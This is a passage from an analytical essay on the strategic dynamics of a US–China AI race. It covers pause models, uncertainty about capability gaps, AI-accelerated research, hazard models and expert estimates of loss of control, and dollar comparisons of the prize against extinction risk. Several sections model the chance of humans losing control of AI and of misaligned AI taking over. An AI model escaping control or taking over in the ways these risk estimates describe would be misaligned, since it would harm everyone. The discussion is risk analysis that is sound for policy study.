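In the model, each side also chooses only once, so a leader that pauses can't resume when it sees the laggard catching up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower month by month. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's work, as ideas and methods spread. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to draw level. A leader in that position can pause for most of a year, spend the time on safety research and restart while still ahead. Putting just under 1 per cent of its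 computing power into capability research, instead of the usual 50 per cent, would also be enough to keep it ahead.

Gan estimates an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27 per cent if both do. On these figures, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a mutual pause by pausing alone. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, however, in which the danger from both countries ends as soon as either finishes development. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7 per cent, but only to 79 per cent if the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too.

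### Not knowing who is ahead

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the size of the gap. They conjecture that uncertainty about it would make a pause easier to sustain, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, whether public knowledge is more dangerous depends on how much luck matters. They use the same formula for luck as Roussel and colleagues, but express it as *decisiveness*, which is 1/σ. In their main example, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge only if decisiveness is above 6, so raising σ from 0.1 (a decisiveness of 10) to 0.2 (a decisiveness of 5) is enough to make secrecy the more dangerous option. The example treats disaster as only slightly worse than losing, so the threshold may differ when *C* is large.

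Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability than when each knows its own. This is because a state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners is worth it.

Secrecy made a large gap dangerous in the missile race of the 1950s, but it may have helped in other cases. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival responded with a programme of its own. By contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind in space. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the satellite programme as urgent, now gave it priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit within four months.

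Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive and therefore less careful. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which alone could explain the urgency.

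Their model also drops Roussel and colleagues' assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's work is dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. When neither state knows its own capabilities or its rival's, and a rival's victory is as bad as disaster, splitting responsibility equally can halve the level of safety both choose.

Governments today have conflicting evidence about the gap between American and Chinese AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. But Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as effectively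 closed. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot had nearly erased the American lead. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found the model significantly below the best recent models at hacking tasks. Comparing public models may not settle the question, since companies keep stronger ones in-house. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by assuming that rivals see a new capability only after a delay.

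Nobody can convert a lead in months into the capability units that Roussel and colleagues use, but small differences in those units can change the outcome. With σ at 0.1 and a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good, equal rivals could sustain a mutual pause. If one side led by 0.1, both would race, and if it led by 0.2, the leader would pause while the laggard raced. Two governments that agreed completely about the danger could therefore still disagree about whether a pause would hold, because they estimated the gap differently.

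## Does being first become worth more as AI improves?

Much of AI's value doesn't depend on who builds it first. If an AI system discovers a new drug, patients in the country that lost the race can eventually take it too. Shared benefits like this make AI more valuable without adding to the first-mover advantage.

The second-mover payoff depends above all on whether the winner can dominate the loser. Suppose winning is worth 100, and coming second is normally worth 80 because the loser can buy or copy most of the technology, but a dominated loser gets −100. If domination is impossible, the first-mover advantage is 20. A 10 per cent chance of domination lowers the expected second-mover payoff to 62, which raises the advantage to 38. A 30 per cent chance raises the advantage to 74. Above about 11 per cent, the threat of domination adds more to the advantage than the ordinary benefits of winning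 do. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever domination is much worse than an ordinary second place. AI progress could therefore make being first worth more by widening the leader's lead, or by making a lead of a given size more dangerous for the loser.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A small lead might grow by itself, because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. A rapid version of this loop is called an *intelligence explosion*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several routes it could take: AI may improve algorithms, design better chips, help factories make more of them, and attract the investment that pays for this.

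The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

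METR, an AI evaluation group, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. They are more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

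METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations, both about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference might also suggest that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, but METR doesn't offer that explanation.

Faster research doesn't necessarily put the leader more months ahead. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets the same help from its AI that the leader got from its own six months earlier. The follower then takes the same path and stays six months behind. But as research speeds up, a six-month lead becomes a larger lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

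The lead will also lengthen in time only if the leader has something the follower will still lack when it reaches the same capability. The most likely candidate is computing power, because every copy of an AI researcher has to run on a chip. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have, so the companies can do much more even with the same model. A country that matched its rival's best model but had a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers.

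American companies have plenty of Nvidia chips, while Chinese companies rely more on efficiency, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Chinese companies have also been able to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. If losing this access forced a company to release a model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Other things being equal, that would add about three months to its lag.

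### Shutting others out

A leader can also protect its position by keeping its methods secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could also pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

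States might gain much more from being first, including a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, AGI would automate most or all labour and greatly speed up economic and technological progress. The leading state would turn that progress into military superiority, and could then prevent anyone else from ever catching up.

The main obstacle to dominating a rival through better AI is the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. But they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such systems and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. On Fearon's view, a country with far better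 AI than its rival could still be unable to disarm it.

### What followers get back

Followers can catch up by copying. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on a better model's outputs, which are often available through ordinary paid access. A state can also steal the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

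Followers can also download *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. They are also much cheaper to use. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on having the most advanced models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Each capable open model improves the second-mover payoff, because it gives followers most of what the leader had a few months earlier.

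Slow adoption also narrows the gap, because new technology has to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice before it changes an economy or an army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a history of earlier general-purpose technologies by Ding and Dafoe, who think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn a lead in AI into military dominance. If an army needs three years to put a new system into use, a rival seven months behind has time to notice before the system is in use.

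### Is the lag growing?

Several groups have measured how far behind followers are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses one from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Bloomberg Intelligence has compared Chinese and American models, according to ChinaTechNews.

| Comparison | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch index | 3 months, 7 points (October 2025) | 4 months, 8 points (average from January 2026) |
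| Open-weight and closed models, Artificial Analysis index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 2 to 3.5 months (June 2026) |
| Chinese and American models, Bloomberg Intelligence | 10 to 15% (average over the previous year) | 6% (June 2026) |

Only the Epoch index shows a growing lag, and the one-point change in the average gap is too small to mean much because it is well within the uncertainty of the scores. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores about 152 (uncertainty range 148 to 159) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about 158 (155 to 166). More recent reports also describe a small gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a Mozilla report, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October.

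The lag is longer in hacking, which matters more for military advantage. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is as good at hacking as closed models were six to seven months earlier.

These figures could understate the lead because they leave out companies' internal models. Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration is clearly visible only when the data include those models. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging all models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leaders have nearly solved an old test, followers can close the gap on it without getting closer on the newest tasks. So the published data offer little evidence that the lead is growing, but they can't rule out a growing lead between companies' internal models.

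### Would the winner be able to dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would get. Dominance may depend on how large the winner's lead is. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but fail against the combined defences of one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that once AI reaches a certain level of capability, it overwhelms everyone with weaker AI, including a rival just one level behind.

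Being first becomes worth more only if the leader can get far ahead and stay there, which could be difficult. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so pushing forward may be harder than catching up, especially when the follower can distil the leader's models or steal them. A state that expected to fall under a rival's control might also sabotage the rival's data centres, or even bomb them. If no country can dominate the others, losing the race is much less frightening, because the other countries can resist the winner together and may eventually catch up.

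The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large technological lead. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could plausibly bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a seven-month lead, the average American lead over China in Epoch AI's data since 2023, would equal almost six years of progress at the normal speed. Theft would help the follower less, because a stolen model would soon be out of date and the follower would still need enough chips to run it. If the explosion came mainly from better algorithms, the leader wouldn't have to build new factories first, and rivals would have less time to notice and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept parts of this argument, granting that better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns to data and computing power, and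 that AI might help companies secure their models.

They answer that an intelligence explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase that risk. This is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that being first is worth little to a winner that keeps control. When comparing *g*, the expected gain from racing, with *c*, the shared catastrophe cost, loss of control is already included in *c*, so lowering the prize for the same reason would count it twice.

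The argument from sabotage has a similar problem. A state would probably risk bombing a rival's data centre only if it thought coming second would be a disaster. So the more likely such attacks are, the larger the first-mover advantage must already look to the state that is behind.

The critique is therefore convincing for a lead of a few months at today's pace of research, but much less so if research becomes ten or more times faster and the leader reaches that pace several months before its rivals.

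### Steady growth, a jump or saturation

Being first might become steadily more valuable. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The lag could then stay at four months while a four-month lead became worth more. In that case, customers would keep paying extra for the newest model, and followers would speed up about as much as leaders.

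Alternatively, the advantage could stay modest for years and then jump when AI takes over almost all of AI research. If AI did half of the research instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go twice as fast. It would go ten times as fast if AI did 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent, so nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a similar bottleneck argument to explain why a huge increase in Anthropic's code needn't mean a huge increase in research progress, though some of his colleagues disagree.

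The last tasks may take a long time to automate. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to run and serve models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside companies. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that in September 2026 the best AI could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80 per cent reliability. The companies' own data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

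Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. The first signs of an approaching jump would be that agents' success rates on their weakest tasks start to catch up with the rest and that the gap between companies' internal and published models grows.

The advantage could also level off. If models a few months old are good enough for most work, buyers will choose the cheapest, and Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that AI models will become a commodity. Signs of this would include falling prices for the newest models and followers catching up on new, difficult tests as well as old ones. Interconnects adds that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability, so followers could fall behind again if they couldn't earn enough to pay for the next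 generation.

Even if the commercial value of being first levels off, its value to governments may keep rising. A company's customers may be happy with an older model, but a military trying to find enemy submarines, or hide its own, may need the best one available.

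## Does mutual racing become more dangerous as AI improves?

The size of the loss, one of the two factors in the expected harm from a catastrophe, clearly grows with capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts harms by scale. Harms that AI already causes, such as car crashes and biased hiring decisions, affect up to hundreds of thousands of people. A catastrophic harm would reach about a tenth of the world's population, but civilisation could recover. An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Only a very capable system could do that through its own actions.

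However, once a catastrophe would destroy everything a player has, greater capability can't make the loss much larger, and the expected loss then depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe. That probability is harder to predict, because more capable systems are harder to control but developers also learn more about controlling them.

### State hazard and step hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. Its *hazard* is the rate per month at which it occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet.

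The hazard has two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates for as long as the system stays in use. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) draws the same distinction using geoengineering. A project might permanently reduce the risks of climate change, but a botched deployment could itself be a catastrophe, and waiting leaves the world exposed to those risks.

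Gan combines the two sources as

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard at the current capability, *v* is the speed at which capability is rising, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and *e* is 2.718. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger, at the current level and at every later one. In the baseline, developers learn about one unit a year, which cuts the hazard at each later level to 36 per cent of what it would have been.

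Slowing down helps because each step comes later, when developers know more. The slower pace doesn't by itself reduce the total step hazard, because halving the speed halves the step hazard per month but doubles the number of months the same climb takes.

Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

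In Gan's baseline, the whole period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe (*H* = 1.39). Progress accelerates, so the second half of the capability gain takes only the last 3 months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in those months. The hazard therefore averages about 2 per cent a month for the first 15 months and about 35 per cent a month for the last 3. The world has a 71 per cent chance of getting through the first 15 months and, if it does, a 35 per cent chance of getting through the rest. By the end, the hazard is still far higher than at the start, even though safety knowledge has cut it to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

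The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan treats 75 per cent as the top of a range and also tries 25 per cent. The concentration of hazard in the last 3 months is also an assumption. The model is useful for working out what would follow if danger rose steeply with capability, but because it rests on these assumptions, it can't be evidence that danger does rise that way.

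### When slowing down lowers the risk

Suppose everyone stops capability research for 12 months at the start of the period but continues safety research. The weakest system stays in use during the pause, which adds about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. The extra year of safety knowledge cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The total is then 0.51, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent. The size of this fall is also an assumption, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the 40 per cent, another of the AI Futures Project's example figures.

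The formulas are more informative about when a pause helps. The table compares the two effects of a pause starting at different points in the 18 months, assuming development then resumes at its previous pace. Each number is the change in cumulative hazard per month of pause, measured at the start of the pause.

| Pause begins after | Added by longer exposure | Removed by extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|
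| 0 months | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| 12 months | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| 15 months | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| 17 months | 18.3% | 5.7% |

After about month 16, a pause makes catastrophe more likely, because a very dangerous system stays in use during the pause and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view and cares most about slowing down late, because smarter AI could help with safety research by then. Gan's baseline excludes this by holding the productivity of safety research constant. A pause at month 17 would lower the risk only if safety research were more than three times as productive as in the baseline. Developers could also take their most dangerous models out of use during a pause, which would remove much of the state hazard. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If the danger continued, a late pause would look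 better because there would be more hazard left to reduce.

Slowing throughout the period lowers the risk in the baseline too. If every company cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of its computing power, the period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent. If they raise it to 95 per cent, the period lasts 14.6 months and the probability is 81 per cent. All of the benefit comes from safety learning. When Gan sets that learning to zero, slowing only lengthens exposure to the risk, and neither the companies nor a regulator has any reason to slow down.

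### Could going faster be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. If the danger each year depends only on the level of technology, civilisation faces less total danger when it passes through each level faster. A level with a hazard of 1 per cent a year carries an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe if it lasts 20 years, but about 10 per cent if it lasts 10. Staying at that level forever would make an eventual catastrophe inevitable.

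Their second argument is that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, as pollution sometimes does when countries get richer, and growth makes the safer period come sooner. The benefit can be small, though. In their simulation, where the hazard today is about 0.1 per cent a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival from roughly 65 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points.

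If the danger comes instead from the steps, the effect of speed on the total hazard depends on how much speed raises the yearly hazard. If doubling the speed exactly doubles the yearly hazard, the total stays the same, because the steps take half as long. This is the case for step hazard in Gan's equation when knowledge is fixed. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, the total doubles. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

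But Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mostly writing about progress in all technologies at once, including the ones that make people safer. A race in AI mainly speeds up capability, while some safety work, such as long trials or new laws, takes time however good the AI is. They give an example in which safety improves only with time, and speeding up the dangerous technology alone can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Gan's model is closer to this case, because safety knowledge grows each month regardless of capability. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI will speed up safety research as much as capability research.

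In their main argument, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that a planner weighs safety against consumption sensibly. They accept that slowing down could reduce risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough. A race in which each side ignores most of the harm it may do to others looks like such a failure.

Society may also be able to reduce the danger without changing the speed of capability research. A forum comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, on an earlier version of their argument, suggests lowering the peak risk by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies a version of this idea to AI. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without changing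 when new capabilities arrive. In a milder scenario, the chance falls from 25 to 14 per cent.

### What experts think the probability is

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Each researcher who got the question saw one of three versions:

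| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers are inconsistent because respondents rated extinction from loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI by any route, which includes loss of control. Different people answered each version, but the gap suggests that many didn't have a settled number in mind. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave much higher figures.

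The choice of respondents matters even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of the first question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, probably in large part because people who attend such events are already worried. Individual experts range from Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero, to Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports both views, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so expertise in building AI may not make someone a good judge of this question. Forecasters at Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate Gan uses for the milder scenario, gave a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100.

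All these figures are for total risk, and the risk added by racing can exceed the total. Suppose a researcher thinks that an all-out race has a one-in-five chance of happening and would bring a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that AI is otherwise safe. The researcher would answer 10 per cent in the survey, although racing adds 50 percentage points.

The AI Futures Project's example is one of the few that compares two ways of developing AI. It puts the risk at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent if the US government caps the risk each company may take, with outside assessors estimating that risk. Racing would then add about 35 percentage points, but both numbers are invented. The researchers surveyed did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be better for humanity.

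### Is safety keeping up?

Developers are making more formal commitments to safety. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

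Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capability research to 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

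Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Meanwhile, frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. No company scored above a D for its preparation for existential risks in a 2025 safety index that Grey and Segerie reproduce, although that grading predates the accord.

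Safety is probably falling behind, though nobody can say by how much. The hopeful evidence is mainly commitments and expectations, while Westover questions whether anyone could tell that safety work had succeeded. A model may still be safe even if nobody can prove it. Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Westover also all published these arguments through the AI Futures Project, so they aren't four independent assessments.

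### Do the prize and the danger rise together?

Katzke and Futerman directly link the stakes of racing to the stakes of catastrophe by arguing that states face a trust dilemma, in which the reasons for racing are also reasons for fear. They say superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it both brought a very rapid leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and could defeat nuclear deterrence.

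Each condition also creates danger. A system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower the country that built it, if that country lost control. A rapid leap leaves little time to learn how to control the system. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. The developer could avoid that threat only if the rival didn't understand what was coming, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself.

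Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two states could go to war with each expecting to win. One of them might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

The argument about control makes a stronger case for the size of the loss than for its probability. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Suppose that being first rather than second is worth 100 and that losing control would mean a loss of 100. Suppose also that racing against a rival that paces raises a country's chance of being first by 25 points and its chance of losing control by 10. Racing then has an expected gain of 25 and an expected loss of 10. If AI becomes ten times as powerful and both stakes grow in proportion, the expected gain is 250 and the expected loss is 100, so racing is still worthwhile. The country would stop wanting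 to race alone only if racing raised the chance of losing control by more than 25 points.

The speed of the leap is their best reason to expect a higher probability. Gan's baseline gives some support, since a shorter period leaves less time for learning and ends in catastrophe more often. But this assumes that safety knowledge grows with calendar time. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, a rapid leap wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous than a slow one.

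The threat of war does link the two stakes, since it grows as coming second becomes worse. Katzke and Futerman's third danger, that whoever controls the system could end democracy at home, is less of a deterrent. Leaders who expected to hold that power themselves might even see it as a benefit of winning.

The link is also weaker for AI that falls short of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that such AI might not give the leading state a decisive advantage. A company can earn much more from better coding agents without making a war or an AI takeover much more likely. The danger can also grow without any increase in the benefit of leading. If a widely available model helped one person design a deadly pathogen, every country would be less safe, and the leader in AI would have gained nothing.

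## Putting the prize and the expected catastrophe in the same units

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh wealth and power against a chance that all its citizens die. Economists compare such different things by converting both to dollars, or both to *utility*, a measure of how well off people are.

The dollar value of the prize is its *present value*. Economists calculate this by reducing future benefits by a *discount rate* for each year of waiting. If a benefit stays the same every year forever, its present value is the annual amount divided by the discount rate. Lowering the rate from 3 to 1 per cent therefore triples the present value of $3 trillion a year, from $100 trillion to $300 trillion.

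Governments use the *value of a statistical life* to express deaths in dollars. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

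### Estimates of the prize

Abraham and colleagues quote an estimate from McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Generative AI accounts for $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion of that, and older kinds of AI and data analysis account for the rest. These are the gains if businesses everywhere use the technology. Only the part that a country would miss by losing the race counts towards the first-mover advantage.

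Other forecasts are far lower. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if AI made 5 per cent of the economy's tasks 10 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.5 per cent. He estimates a rise of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* translates into 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of GDP. Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent of world GDP, or $7 trillion, also over ten years, according to Economic Policy's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Acemoglu's figure relies on early evidence about which tasks AI can do, and AI can now do many more. His method also assumes that AI affects the economy only by making tasks cheaper, which leaves out an intelligence explosion.

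A more recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how fast the US economy would grow. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent a year. Economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year, which would make the economy $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. If the two paths diverged steadily from 2025, the extra output up to 2050 would have a present value of roughly $70 trillion at a 3 per cent discount rate.

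The most extreme models are those of explosive growth, in which AI takes over invention. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) cites Tom Davidson's tentative 2021 estimate of a 30 per cent chance that growth will exceed 30 per cent a year for ten years before 2100. Ten years at that rate would make the economy almost 14 times as large.

### One state's calculation

In a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, the loss of everyone is valued at $3,400 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. That is almost 120 times what the country produces in a year. If the first-mover advantage is $100 trillion and racing raises the country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the expected gain from racing, *g* in Abraham and colleagues' condition, is $20 trillion. Racing then breaks even at an added extinction risk of about 0.6 per cent,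 because 0.6 per cent of $3,400 trillion is about $20 trillion. With the official $14.2 million per life, the break-even risk is about 0.4 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation with other values for the first-mover advantage, using a discount rate of 3 per cent. Every row except the one with the round figure counts the whole benefit of AI as if the loser got none of it, which makes racing look better than it should.

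| First-mover advantage | Present value | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's upper estimate of the US gain, every year forever | $15 trillion | 0.09% |
| US gain to 2050 from rapid AI progress | $70 trillion | 0.4% |
| Round figure | $100 trillion | 0.6% |
| McKinsey's upper estimate for the whole world, every year forever | $850 trillion | 5% |

Even a country that captured every dollar of McKinsey's estimate shouldn't race if doing so added more than 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing one, and the AI Futures Project's example implies that racing adds about 35 points. If the added risk is close to either figure, the economic gain can't justify racing.

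But many advocates of racing worry more about domination than about lost income. Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser's payoff is positive, but a country that lost its sovereignty might well put that payoff far below zero. Sovereignty has no market price, but the harm of losing it can be compared with the harm of death. Suppose citizens consider living under a foreign power's control a tenth as bad as dying. Defeat then costs the country another $340 trillion, and the first-mover advantage rises from $100 trillion to $440 trillion.

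| How bad defeat is, compared with everyone dying | First-mover advantage | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of sovereignty | $100 trillion | 0.6% |
| 10% as bad | $440 trillion | 2.6% |
| 50% as bad | $1,800 trillion | 10.6% |
| 100% as bad | $3,500 trillion | 20.6% |

In the last row, the country will accept about one percentage point of extra extinction risk for each point that racing adds to its chance of winning. The true figure is higher, because a country that would otherwise be dominated has less to lose from a catastrophe. If racing raised its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, it would break even at an added extinction risk of about 29 per cent.

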